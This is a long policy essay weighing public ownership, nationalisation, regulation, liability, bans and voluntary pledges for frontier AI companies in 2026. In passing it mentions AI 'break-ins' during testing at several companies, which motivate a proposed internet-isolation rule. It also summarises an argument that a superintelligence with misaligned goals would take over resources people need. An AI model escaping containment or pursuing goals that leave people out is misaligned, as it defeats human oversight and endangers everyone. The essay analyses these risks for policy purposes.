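In *How Public Equity Can Promote a Revived American Democracy*, Wilkins and Tucker (2026) defend public stakes as a way to give people a say in how a handful of companies change work and public debate. They criticise the Trump administration for taking stakes with little or no public discussion, and note that public bodies in Europe own all or part of companies such as Volkswagen, Renault and British Steel. They think such ownership limits job losses to other countries and brings companies closer to the national interest.

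A government can hold a large stake in a company and still miss misconduct. The German state of Lower Saxony holds a fifth of Volkswagen's votes and has seats on its supervisory board, as it did when the company was fitting diesel cars with software to cheat emissions tests. American regulators exposed the cheating in 2015. The board seats may well have protected jobs in Lower Saxony, but the state did not learn of the cheating through them.

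### One shareholder in every company

Public ownership could help with existential risk in a way its supporters seldom mention. In the earlier game, the two companies rush, although each would do better if both were careful. Suppose a public fund owned half of each company and so received half of their combined payoff.

| What the companies do | Combined payoff | Public fund's half | Private owners of the first company |
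|---|---|---|---|
| Both careful | 10 | 5 | 2.5 |
| Only the first company rushes | 6 | 3 | 3 |
| Both rush | 6 | 3 | 1.5 |

The fund does best when both companies are careful, because it gains nothing when one takes business from the other. The private owners of the first company still want it to rush if its rival is careful. The outcome therefore depends heavily on who has the deciding vote and on any foreign rival in which the fund owns nothing.

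The American Action Forum, a conservative think tank, sees the same feature as a threat to competition. It notes that US law bars one person from being a director or officer of two competing companies. The bill would put government representatives with identical goals on every company's board. They would probably vote alike, which could lead to higher prices or fewer new products even if they never met.

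The bill forbids the commission to vote in ways that coordinate the "competitive conduct" of rival companies. The Forum doubts that anyone could enforce this. If someone did, the ban might prevent the most valuable thing the fund could do about existential risk, which is to have all the companies slow down together. Congress could add an exception for safety, but would then have to distinguish a pause for safety from an agreement to restrict supply.

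### Competition, speech and state power

R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), by Adam Thierer, objects to every form of public ownership. Thierer calls outright government ownership "hard" nationalisation and small stakes or profit-sharing deals "soft" nationalisation. He argues that markets reveal which ideas work by letting many companies try them. If the state were a part-owner, he says, officials would have to decide which firms to support and which technical approaches to develop, and new ideas would face political obstacles.

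The objection is strongest against a single national AI company. With several half-public companies, investors could still back different approaches, but they would have to accept a government director in each. Thierer's alternative is broad-based taxes or rules that apply to everyone. Nathan Sanders and Schneier also prefer a tax to a public stake, even though they want much more public control over AI than Thierer does.

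R Street says state control also endangers speech and freedom. David Sacks, Trump's former adviser on AI, raised a similar concern, saying that nationalisation would speed up a "corporate-government fusion" that was already under way (Fortune, 2026). He warned of a Chinese-style social credit system, in which the state rewards and punishes citizens for their behaviour. He thought a central government AI would have even more power over information and behaviour than a central bank's digital currency, and said officials could use AI against conservatives (Fortune, 2026).

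This worry is reasonable whichever party is in power. If an official orders a company to change what its chatbot says about an election, the company can challenge the order in court. A request from a director who represents half of the shares would be harder to challenge, and the public might never hear of it. The bill would make the commission publish its votes every quarter, but this would not reveal informal pressure.

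But a private owner can also change what a chatbot says, and does not have to publish anything. Users who distrust one owner can now switch to another company's chatbot, but switching would protect them less if the commission had directors at every large American company. The United States government can also pressure AI companies without owning them, as OpenAI found in the summer of 2026.

### OpenAI's offer and the Trump administration

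The Trump administration has taken stakes in private companies far more readily than its recent predecessors. It had made 30 such deals, worth $27 billion, by July 2026, according to *16 Nobel laureates just warned AI could displace workers* (Schena, 2026). The best known is the 9.9 per cent stake it took in the chipmaker Intel in August 2025. Intel's shares rose by nearly 400 per cent over the following year, which supports the stake as an investment but does not show whether it affected Intel's conduct.

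Trump said in June 2026 that a public stake in AI companies could almost become "a partnership with the American public" (Axios' *Trump* (2026)). People in the industry were then discussing stakes of 1 to 5 per cent. Munis cites a report that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick favoured a sovereign wealth fund, while Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wanted to put the shares into Trump Accounts, the government's investment accounts for children.

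In early July, news emerged that OpenAI had offered the government 5 per cent of the company. Altman wanted other AI laboratories to give up a similar share. Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* (2026) points out that the White House was still deciding when OpenAI could release its most powerful models widely. Tom's Hardware reports that the offer came days after the government delayed one of those models, GPT-5.6. An investor in both OpenAI and Anthropic told Axios that the proposal looked more like a "political move" than a way to share wealth.

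The timing makes that suspicion understandable, but a 5 per cent stake would give the government only about 4 cents more of each extra dollar of profit. The political effect could be larger than the financial one. A president who had promised voters a share in OpenAI's success might find it embarrassing to block its next model. OpenAI could also benefit from the government's goodwill without changing how it is run.

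A government stake in AI companies would not necessarily help people harmed by AI. Schena, who studies sovereign wealth funds, notes that income from the government's existing shares is not set aside for a specific purpose, and that no rule would direct income from AI shares to workers who had lost their jobs.

Congress would probably have to pass a new law before the government could take a stake in AI laboratories, Axios reports. The government acquired its Intel shares under the CHIPS Act, which subsidises chipmakers. Google, Meta and Anthropic had not said they would take part in a deal. Anthropic had not discussed a stake with the White House by early July, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic, White House Have Not Discussed Government Stake in Firm* (2026), although the company has supported the general idea of national wealth funds with stakes in AI.

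Sanders's bill faces larger obstacles. It had no cosponsors when he introduced it, and Republicans controlled Congress. Altman told Sanders that he supported public equity but not a 50 per cent stake. The libertarian Cato Institute (2026) objects to the plan and cites the law professor Ilya Somin, who considers it unconstitutional. Courts would have to decide whether a levy that companies can pay only in new shares is a tax or a taking of private property, for which the Constitution requires compensation. Cato also argues that Trump's stakes set a precedent for Sanders's plan, because once the government owns shares, the remaining dispute is over who controls them.

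The public is much more favourable to the proposal than Congress is. In a June 2026 survey that Schena describes, about seven in ten Americans said the government should require AI companies to transfer half of their stock to a sovereign wealth fund. The survey does not show whether people wanted safer AI, an annual payment or less power for billionaires, or whether they would have preferred a tax. Support might fall once opponents campaign against the bill. Sanders says that AI companies can spend "huge amounts of money" to defeat candidates who want sensible regulation.

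### Taxes and a public option

Nathan Sanders and Schneier would pursue the two aims of the senator's bill separately, using a tax to raise money for the public and a public option to influence how companies behave. They mention a tax on tokens, the small units of text that AI models process, and Senator Elizabeth Warren's proposal to tax the energy that data centres use.

These taxes would weaken the government's interest in the industry's growth, because the government would gain nothing from a higher share price or a monopoly's profits. Some interest would remain, since the taxes raise more money when people use more AI. An energy tax would also give companies a reason to use less power, because wasting it would raise their tax bill.

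Nathan Sanders and Bruce Schneier give Apertus as an example of a public option. Researchers at Swiss universities built this language model on an existing public supercomputer, using appropriately licensed data and renewable energy. Sanders and Schneier admit that its performance does not seriously compete with that of the latest models from OpenAI and Anthropic, but they think it is far better on transparency, sustainability and compliance with European law, including copyright.

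A public model can restrain private companies only if customers would switch to it. Suppose a private chatbot is worth $20 a month to a user, and a free public one is worth $8. The company can then impose up to $12 a month in fees and harm, such as intrusive advertising or loss of privacy, before the user leaves. If the private chatbot improves until it is worth $30, that limit rises to $22. The public option would need frequent and expensive improvements to keep up.

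A public alternative also reduces only the harms that customers notice and care about. Someone who is tired of sponsored answers might switch to Apertus, but a person who enjoys a chatbot's flattery may not. The public tool would protect rejected job applicants only if employers chose it. Few customers would switch in order to reduce the risk of human extinction.

A public model could still be useful with few customers. Researchers can study its training data and methods, which frontier companies mostly keep secret, and a government that has trained its own model is better able to judge what companies tell it. Apertus provides some of these benefits at far lower cost than public ownership of half the AI industry, and without requiring the government to run private companies.

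### Nationalisation

Full nationalisation would replace all private shareholders. R Street describes two waves of interest in it, one after the launch of ChatGPT and another after Anthropic said in 2026 that its Mythos model was too powerful for immediate public release. Nathan Sanders and Schneier object to the senator's fund but are willing to nationalise OpenAI and Anthropic as a last resort. The difference in ownership helps reconcile these positions. A government that owned a whole company could decide to stop seeking profit, whereas a half-owner would have to deal with private investors who still wanted it.

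O'Neill and colleagues would treat AI as a commons and suggest turning the main AI laboratories into non-profits under collective ownership. They also see a strong case for nationalising AI development or moving it to an international institution like CERN, the European physics laboratory, because AI affects all of humanity and not only the companies' employees. They quote Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, who compared leaving superintelligence to a start-up with letting Uber improvise the atomic bomb.

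The comparison with the bomb supports public control over access to a dangerous technology more than it supports the idea that a public owner would be patient. The United States built the bomb in a government project because it feared Germany would build one first, and the Soviet Union then raced to catch up. The Soviet state also owned and ran the Chernobyl nuclear plant. O'Neill and colleagues cite research suggesting that not-for-profit and democratically owned companies respond better to people's needs and to environmental problems than ordinary companies do, but this is not evidence about rare accidents with a new technology.

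If a government merged all its country's AI laboratories, it would end the race between them and could give every safety team access to the most capable models. It would also put the most powerful AI under a single chain of command, which worries researchers who study AI-enabled coups. An international laboratory might reduce both dangers, because several governments would have to agree on how to use its models. But to stop the race between countries, it would need to include both the United States and China, or at least persuade whichever stayed outside to accept the same limits.

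The price is another obstacle. Anthropic alone was worth roughly $1.5 trillion at its listing. A government that bought several such companies at market price would need to borrow enormous sums, and one that refused to pay would face the same constitutional challenge as the senator's bill.

### What happened when owners changed in other industries

No country has nationalised a frontier AI company, so the best evidence on ownership and safety comes from other industries. Two well-known studies, one on nuclear plants and one on nursing homes in the United States, reached opposite conclusions.

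From the late 1990s, as several states opened their electricity markets to competition, utilities sold about half of US nuclear reactors to independent power companies. Regulators had set the utilities' prices to cover their costs. The new owners sold electricity at market prices, so they kept the gains from running a plant better and lost money when it stood idle. Critics feared that these companies would neglect safety to produce more power.

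Catherine Hausman tested this in *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety* (2014). She compared changes in safety at the reactors that utilities sold with changes over the same period at those they kept, to remove trends that affected all reactors. Her measures included fires and workers' exposure to radiation. She found that safety did not get worse after the sales and that some measures improved, while the plants produced more electricity. Lucas Davis and Catherine Wolfram had earlier estimated that deregulation and consolidation raised the reactors' operating performance by about 10 per cent, mostly through fewer and shorter outages.

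*Owner Incentives and Performance in Healthcare* (Gupta, Howell and colleagues, 2024) found that American nursing homes did worse after private equity firms bought them. These firms usually borrow to buy a company and aim to sell it at a profit within a few years. A simple comparison of death rates would mislead, because the nursing homes they bought took in healthier patients. The researchers therefore used the distance from each patient's home to different nursing homes. Patients often choose a nearby nursing home, and whether the nearest one belongs to private equity should have little to do with how ill they are.

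They found that private equity ownership raised deaths among short-stay patients on Medicare, the public insurance programme for older people, by 11 per cent. If 100 of every 1,000 such patients would otherwise have died, that means 11 more deaths. Nurse staffing and compliance with care standards both fell, which helps to explain the result. The estimate applies most directly to patients whose choice depended on distance, and may differ for others.

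Neither study tested public ownership. Most of the utilities that sold reactors were private companies themselves, and many nursing homes were run for profit before private equity bought them. The studies compare private owners that make money in different ways. Their results are evidence that such differences can improve or worsen safety, but do not show whether a government would run OpenAI more safely than its present owners do.

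The most likely explanation for the opposite results is that carelessness hurt the reactor owners themselves, while in nursing homes it mainly hurt patients. A reactor that shuts down unexpectedly earns nothing until it restarts, and federal inspectors work at every plant. A nursing home that employs fewer nurses saves money immediately, and patients and their families often cannot tell how good the care is. An AI company whose service keeps failing loses customers, much as a reactor owner loses revenue, but one whose chatbot slowly makes some users dependent is more like the nursing home. A publicly owned laboratory could also save money by employing too few safety testers, so it would need independent inspectors too.

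## Regulating or banning AI without changing who owns it

If a public laboratory would need independent inspectors too, governments might get most of the safety they want by inspecting private companies without changing who owns them. The break-ins of 2026 support this view, because they happened at companies with very different structures. A law could require developers to prove that a test machine is cut off from the internet before they use it. The same law would apply to Anthropic, Meta or a state laboratory, and would cost far less than buying either company. Hausman's study of nuclear reactors is also encouraging, since safety held up under new owners while federal inspectors stayed at the plants.

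Someone can hold this view and still accept that the pursuit of profit does damage. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, his September call for a slowdown, Amodei (2026) concedes that commercial incentives can spur a race to the bottom. Karpf (2026), who does not want the AI industry to police itself, agrees in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* and adds that regulation shapes those incentives by rewarding some uses of a technology and punishing others. If the legal penalties for carelessness are large enough, even a greedy owner has a reason to be careful.

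### Amodei's plan

On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive outlined possible legislation for frontier companies in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). None of the five principles it proposes would change a company's owners, board or business model. The last column of the table lists what each measure would need.

| Measure | What companies would have to accept | What it needs in order to work |
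|---|---|---|
| Risk assessments | An assessment whenever they start to train a new frontier model or use one internally, and public disclosure of serious incidents | Outsiders who can tell whether an assessment is honest |
| Outside testing | Tests by government agencies or organisations they license | Skilled staff, good tests and enough time |
| Embedded evaluators | Outsiders who work inside the company with roughly an employee's access | Evaluators whose careers do not depend on the company |
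| A waiting period | A delay of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much more capable model can help to build the next one | A definition of "much more capable", and records of how the company uses its own models |
| Pacing | A block on training or using models whose safety has not kept up with their abilities | Advance notice of training runs, and a fair procedure for disputes |

Parekh (2026), in *AI*, compares the embedded evaluators to bank examiners, who work on site. He thinks the power to stop a training run deserves more attention because it comes close to a "license to train". A rule that applied only when a company released a model would not have covered the break-ins, which happened during testing.

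The value of outside testing depends on the agency that does it. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) examines a framework that would require a test by CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, before each release. CAISI could not block a release, and a company could go ahead if the centre missed its deadline. Suppose five companies each release a model every two months, and CAISI has one team that needs 20 days per model. The team can test three models in the time the companies release five, so the companies could legally release 40 per cent of their models untested.

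Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimates that a waiting period of 60 to 90 days, starting in January 2027, would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all office work by three and a half to five months. These are medians from a model with wide uncertainty, and they rest on the generous assumption that the wait applies to every small improvement. Lifland, who works at the AI Futures Project, supports most of the plan but would prefer to cap the computing power companies use for research on more capable AI. A cap would not require officials to judge whether a particular model was safe. Amodei suggested a cap in September but now prefers limits based on what models can do, because such limits reward a company for making its models safer.

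### Who could afford to comply

David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's council on science and technology, called the plan "regulatory capture". He argued that such rules impose "fixed costs that big labs can absorb" but that the many small companies that customise models cannot (VandeHei and Allen, 2026, *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*).

Suppose complying with a law that requires AI testing costs $20 million a year. OpenAI, with revenue of about $50 billion, would spend 0.04 per cent of its revenue on compliance, while a start-up with revenue of $40 million would spend half. The law could therefore protect Anthropic and OpenAI from competition even if every test were useful and all its drafters were sincere.

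The effect of such a law depends largely on which companies it covers. Anthropic's earlier framework, published in June 2026, would require tests only for models trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations whose developers had over $500 million in AI revenue or spent over $1 billion on AI research, according to the marketing firm Digital Applied (2026). The start-up in the example would pay nothing, and a company just above the revenue threshold would pay 4 per cent.

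Sacks objects to a threshold based on computing power. In October he wrote that a bill drafted by Anthropic was circulating in Congress and would eventually "sweep in most of Silicon Valley". 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) also quotes him saying that some of the bill's ideas could be reasonable if they applied only to true frontier companies. At the end of November he pointed out that the proposed threshold of 10²⁵ calculations is about a hundredth of what the leading models use, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026).

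He is right to object to a threshold based on computing power alone, since ordinary companies will cross it as computing gets cheaper. The objection is much weaker against a bill that keeps the revenue and research conditions from June. The two men may agree more than they appear to, because Amodei's November plan is for companies at or near the frontier.

A high threshold that exempts small companies spares start-ups the expense but leaves their models untested. VandeHei and Allen note that safety advocates have long worried about smaller models, especially ones that anyone can download and strip of their safeguards.

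Sacks had earlier accused Amodei of wanting a "DMV for AI", after the American offices that issue driving licences. Kahn (2026), in *David Sacks accuses Anthropic's Dario Amodei*, replies that licensing does not necessarily lead to regulatory capture and that plenty of industries thrive under safety regulation. The aircraft and medicine industries do, for example. But an industry can thrive while newcomers struggle to enter it, so Kahn's reply is a better answer to the fear that regulation will ruin AI than to the fear that it will protect Anthropic from competitors.

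### Liability and compulsory insurance

*Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Sacks prefers product liability to official approval. *Law Proofing the Future* (Dickinson, 2026) gives the fullest argument for this approach. It argues that laws written for one technology tend to entrench the largest companies and go out of date, because legislators have to guess how the technology will develop. Judges can instead apply old principles to new cases, since "fraud is still fraud". Liability also doesn't require a new agency, which the industry could capture.

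*On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying that regulation should supplement liability, and that a company should not escape liability by complying with AI law. Anthropic (2026) took the same position in its June framework. This counts somewhat against the charge of regulatory capture, because a company that wanted regulation for its own protection would probably ask for immunity in return, and Anthropic has asked Congress not to grant it.

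The European Union will soon rely more on liability. Under rules that apply from 9 December 2026, software counts as a product, and an injured person has to show that it was defective but not that its maker was careless. The rules also cover medically recognised psychological harm, which could help people injured by chatbots.

Liability deters a company only up to the amount it can pay, as the earlier game showed. Compulsory insurance is one remedy. Suppose a developer worth $2 billion has a 1 per cent chance each year of causing a $40 billion accident, and could cut that chance to 0.2 per cent by spending $100 million. Without insurance it can lose only $2 billion, so the precaution is worth just $16 million to it and it won't take it. If it has to insure the full $40 billion at a fair price, the precaution lowers its annual premium from $400 million to $80 million, and the $320 million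 saving exceeds the cost.

Compulsory insurance works only if the insurer can estimate the risk and check that the company has taken precautions. Insurers can estimate the risk for cars because they have records of millions of accidents, but they have no similar records for frontier AI. If no insurer will offer cover, compulsory insurance amounts to a ban.

American nuclear liability law is one compromise. Each plant operator must buy insurance, and all operators must contribute to a shared fund after a serious accident. The insurance and the fund together provide roughly $16 billion. Federal law caps the industry's liability at about that amount, so the public bears the risk of any damage beyond it.

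Insurance and lawsuits cannot compensate anyone after human extinction. *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), by the law professor Gabriel Weil, proposes that when a company causes a smaller accident that could easily have been a catastrophe, courts should make it pay extra damages for the risk it took. This would give developers a financial reason to avoid catastrophes, including those that no court would survive to judge. But it helps only if small accidents come first and judges can recognise them as near misses.

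### Private inspectors

In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, Ball (2025) thinks a single government regulator would adapt too slowly to AI. He proposes that the government authorise and oversee several private bodies, each with its own standards, and that developers can choose to submit to one of them. If the body certifies that a developer has met a heightened standard of care, the developer is protected from lawsuits over harm customers cause by misusing its models.

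Ball would regulate AI companies rather than individual models, though this would still regulate their conduct without changing who owns them. He argues that thresholds based on a model's training go out of date quickly, and some missed the first reasoning models, which were plainly at the frontier. Inspectors of the whole company could look at its research practices and at models it never releases.

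Such a scheme could fail as credit rating agencies did before the 2008 financial crisis. Banks chose and paid the agencies that rated their products, and the agencies gave top ratings to many products that later collapsed. AI developers would similarly have a reason to choose the most lenient inspector. Ball's design includes safeguards against this, but it depends on competition between inspectors. The Institute for Security and Technology suggests that because there are only about five frontier companies, a government could do the assessments itself, perhaps faster and more independently.

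Ball and Amodei disagree most clearly about lawsuits. Ball needs to offer companies legal protection because joining his scheme is voluntary. Amodei would make inspection compulsory, so he doesn't need to offer this. Ball's version might be easier to pass, but if inspectors miss a danger and a customer uses the model to harm people, those people may be unable to sue the company that built it.

### Laws that already apply

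Frontier companies already face binding rules in Europe and California, and will soon face them in New York.

| Law | Main duties | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, rules for general-purpose models (since August 2025) | Assess and reduce serious risks from the most capable models, keep them secure and report serious incidents | 3 per cent of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |
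| California's SB 53 (since January 2026) | Publish a safety framework and follow it, report critical incidents and protect whistleblowers | $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Similar to California's, with faster incident reports | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

*Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, finds that the same few measures, including safety frameworks, public disclosure and risk assessments, recur across American and international rules. Companies in several places therefore face broadly similar duties, whatever their legal form. Meta, for example, refused to sign the EU's voluntary code of practice in 2025, but the AI Act still applies to it.

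The penalties differ greatly. A company with annual revenue of $50 billion takes in $1 million in less than 11 minutes, whereas the EU could fine it up to $1.5 billion. The European Commission has been able to impose these fines since August 2026, and it can also order a company to withdraw a model from the European market. California and New York rely mostly on disclosure.

Companies also write many of the standards that these laws enforce. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) studied the frameworks of 12 companies and notes that legislation increasingly treats such frameworks as a way to hold companies to account. California's SB 53 lets the state punish a company for breaking its own framework, but the company may weaken the framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons. The law would not have stopped Anthropic from dropping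 its promise to pause. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposes to go further than the state laws by requiring companies to report regularly on overall risk and use independent evaluators.

No federal law does this yet. *Congress moves at tech pace* describes the closest attempt, the FRONTIER Act, which a bipartisan group introduced in the House in July 2026.

### The argument for a ban

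Inspection and liability assume that a careful company can build advanced AI safely. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute deny this in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Developers do not write an AI system's goals. They adjust billions of numbers until the system behaves well in training, and they cannot read its goals from those numbers.
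2. The goals that result may resemble the intended ones only loosely. Evolution, for example, gave people a taste for energy-rich food, and people went on to invent sweeteners that contain no energy.
3. A superintelligence whose goals left people out would take the resources they need to live, and they could not stop it.
4. Engineers usually learn from failures, but nobody would survive this one to learn from it.

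If all four claims are true, a superintelligence built by a nationalised laboratory or a charity would be as deadly as one built by Meta. Ownership would not matter until everyone had stopped building superintelligence, and a ban that exempted the government's own laboratories would be useless.

The second and fourth claims are the most disputed. Amodei believes developers can make the risks "very small" with the right choices, and says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. He thinks a pause is infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. Lifland expects safe superintelligence to take many more years of research, and wants the United States to pause now and seek an agreement with China. If China refused, he would have the United States resume development as slowly as it could without losing to China.

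The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Sanders and Representative Casar introduced in the US Congress in September 2026, would outlaw superintelligent AI, pause advanced AI development and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. It would also outlaw systems with certain "precursor" traits, because a law that applied only to a finished superintelligence would take effect too late. Choosing traits that today's products lack is difficult, and Reason argued in *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (November 2026) that the bill fails to do so.

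Yudkowsky and Soares would limit computing power. They suggest that nobody should own more than eight of the most advanced chips of 2024 without international monitoring. Inspectors can count chips more easily than they can judge whether a model has a dangerous trait, but such a low limit would bring many universities and ordinary businesses under monitoring.

In November Casar said that a narrower ban on recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI, was a priority for the next Congress. Amodei's waiting period would also restrict this, but only for two or three months for each model.

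A ban would end part of a company's business without changing its owners or board. If it applied only to future models, OpenAI could keep selling its current ones, but investors who had paid for rapid growth would lose a great deal. If it also covered current models, OpenAI could lose most of its revenue. The senator's two bills conflict because his sovereign wealth fund would be worth $7 trillion only if investors expected AI companies to keep growing, and his ban would give them good reason to doubt that.

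### Whether companies can block the rules

Critics who want structural change can reply that companies this rich will defeat or dilute any rule that threatens them. Wei, Ezell, Gabrieli and Deshpande asked 17 AI policy experts about this for *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (2024). The experts worried mainly that regulatory capture would lead to no regulation, weak regulation or regulation with the wrong priorities. Fifteen said companies exerted influence by setting the agenda, 13 mentioned advocacy and ten mentioned influence over academic research. The study records expert opinion from before most of the present laws existed, and does not measure how often companies got the policies they wanted.

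The industry has spent far more since then. In 2025 Meta reported spending about $26 million on federal lobbying, while OpenAI and Anthropic each reported about $3 million. Leading the Future, a campaign group whose backers include the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said it had raised $125 million that year. It supports candidates who favour light regulation. But the companies do not all want the same laws. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who want stronger safeguards.

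Several AI bills were weakened before becoming law. After California's governor vetoed SB 1047 in 2024, the state passed the milder SB 53. New York's legislature approved RAISE Act fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, but the version Governor Kathy Hochul agreed to sign reduced them to $1 million and $3 million. Companies had lobbied against both original bills, so their influence is a plausible explanation, although the governors may also have had their own doubts.

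The industry has also lost political fights over regulation. Several large technology companies supported a proposed ten-year ban on state AI laws, but the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it in July 2025. President Trump later signed an order to curtail state AI laws, but Parekh reports that both Republican-run and Democratic-run states kept passing them. In November 2026 Democrats won both houses of Congress, and candidates who wanted tougher rules on data centres won governorships in states including Texas, Ohio and Georgia. Voters had many other reasons for their choices, and any federal bill will still need the president's signature.

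Money does not always bring goodwill either. *Washington's message to AI execs* (Curi, 2026) reports that Washington is losing patience with AI companies' leaders and has begun to see them as a political liability.

Officials can sometimes act without a new law. In October 2026 the Federal Trade Commission confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible violations of consumer protection law. It reportedly sought documents about safety incidents, safeguards and privacy (CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*). Later that month it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, and Anthropic said the investigation could force changes to how it designs its models (Axios' *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*). The commission is using its long-standing power over unfair or deceptive practices, which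 applies to companies of any size. That power is better suited to cases where a company breaks a safety promise than to cases where a company is honest about a dangerous training run.

Companies might capture regulators by flooding them with technical information. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) tested this by analysing 2,664 public comments on 40 proposed federal AI rules and requests for information. Businesses cited less evidence than other groups in comments of the same length, while universities, civil society groups and government bodies cited more research and law. Tran and colleagues found little support for the idea that public comments alone lead to this kind of capture. They did not study private meetings or campaign donations, or test which comments regulators followed.

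If corporate power is a reason to expect regulation to be captured, it is also a reason to expect structural change to fail. A company that can defeat a requirement to test its models would fight much harder against losing half its shares or its cloud business, and it would face the same legislators.

Supporters of structural change can answer that it has to succeed only once, whereas a rule needs defending every year. Suppose a testing law has a 30 per cent chance of passing, and then a 10 per cent chance each year that a later government guts it. Its chance of being in force ten years after the vote is about 10 per cent. A break-up with only a 10 per cent chance of passing would be about as likely to be in force by then, provided nobody could reverse it. But mergers can reverse a break-up. The American telephone monopoly AT&T split up in 1984, and by the end of 2006 mergers had brought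 much of it back together under the same name.

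## Agreements among executives and governments

An agreement among company executives has their consent from the start, whereas a break-up, a ban or a testing law has to get through a court or a legislature, where companies can fight it. In 2026, several executives who had competed for years asked for a way to slow down together, and six companies signed a safety accord with President Trump.

Someone who favours elite discussion need not think the companies are well organised. They may simply doubt that anyone will reorganise them in time.

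### Why talks might be enough

Very few people decide how fast frontier AI advances. When Trump wanted promises from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia, their leaders all sat at one White House table, as Basu reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (2026). If these leaders all agreed to hold back a dangerous kind of model, no other American company could build it soon.

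AI executives also know things that outsiders don't. OpenAI has tracked one measure of its models' progress since at least 2019 but made it public only in November 2026, according to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026). A legislator who wanted to base a limit on that measure in 2024 would not have had the figures.

Executives can also act faster than legislatures. California passed SB 53, a fairly mild disclosure law, almost three years after the launch of ChatGPT. Transformer's *Dario Amodei’s warnings don’t add up* cites this delay to argue that companies should push for binding rules now, since waiting for more evidence could leave too little time. But the delay also strengthens the case for talks, because a pledge can cover the period before a law passes.

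Finally, a pledge is easy to reverse. If a slowdown proves unnecessary, companies can end it within days, whereas a government that had split Google's AI laboratory from its search engine could not easily reunite them. Someone unsure how dangerous AI is might sensibly try the reversible measure first. But a company can also abandon a pledge when the danger is real and the pledge has become expensive. Anthropic dropped its promise to pause before the promise had required it to do so.

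### Promise, monitoring and reputation

A voluntary commitment is supposed to work in three steps. A company makes a public promise, outsiders check whether the company keeps it, and customers, employees, investors or officials punish the company if it doesn't. The company has a reason to keep the promise if it expects the punishment to hurt it more than taking the promised precaution would.

Suppose a safety test costs $50 million, and a company would lose $500 million in business if outsiders caught it skipping the test. The test is worth doing if the chance of getting caught is above 10 per cent. Now suppose the company has promised to delay a model by two months, which would cost it $2 billion. If breaking that promise would also lose it $500 million in business, the company would come out $1.5 billion ahead by breaking it, even if outsiders were certain to notice. Reputation can therefore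 enforce cheap precautions much more easily than a long pause.

Customers also have less power to punish a broken promise if every company breaks it, because they have nowhere better to go. And the promise doesn't bind companies that never signed it. Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, made this point in September 2023 when he called for rules to cover "rogue companies" that would "seek the lowest common denominator" (Akin's *Senate Holds First Closed-Door AI Forum* (2023)).

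### The White House pledges of 2023

Seven companies made voluntary commitments to the Biden White House in July 2023, and eight more joined that September. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2024) records that Apple joined in July 2024. The commitments included testing models before release, telling users when content was AI-generated, and protecting model weights, the files that contain a trained model.

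Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) scored all 16 companies in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* They drew up a detailed rubric for the eight commitments and gave credit only for behaviour companies had publicly disclosed. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 per cent, and the average was 53 per cent. On protecting model weights, the average was only 17 per cent, and 11 companies scored zero.

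A company that scored zero may still have protected its model weights and kept the details private for security. But if it discloses nothing, outsiders can't check whether it kept its promise. A high score is also hard to interpret, because OpenAI might have tested its models even without the pledge. The study is better evidence of how well outsiders could check the promises than of how much the promises changed what companies did.

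### The closed Senate forums

Schumer and three other senators held nine private AI Insight Forums between September and December 2023. Fortune (2023) counted 165 guests. According to Miller's *US Senate AI 'Insight Forum' Tracker* (2023), around 60 per cent of the 22 guests at the first forum were public figures from well-known technology companies, including Mark Zuckerberg, Sam Altman and Elon Musk. Later forums had a more mixed guest list. The row for the eighth forum is a count from Miller's guest list.

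| Forum | Guests | Industry | Civil society, unions and think tanks | Academia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Third, on jobs | 15 | 4 | 8 | 3 |
| Eighth, on catastrophic risk | 17 | 7 | 6 | 4 |
| First six combined | 108 | 44 | nearly 40 | 14 |

Before the first meeting, Schumer defended the guest list as "balanced and diverse" (Axios' *Tech CEOs descend on Washington for AI forum* (2023)). The series as a whole gives him some support. But Maya Wiley, a civil rights leader who attended the first forum, described a "power differential in the room" between people like her and the companies (Brennan Center's *Senate AI Hearings Highlight Increased Need for Regulation*). Most of the 21 guests at the last forum, on national security, came from or had links to the technology and defence industries. Only two civil liberties groups and one union were there to offer a different view.

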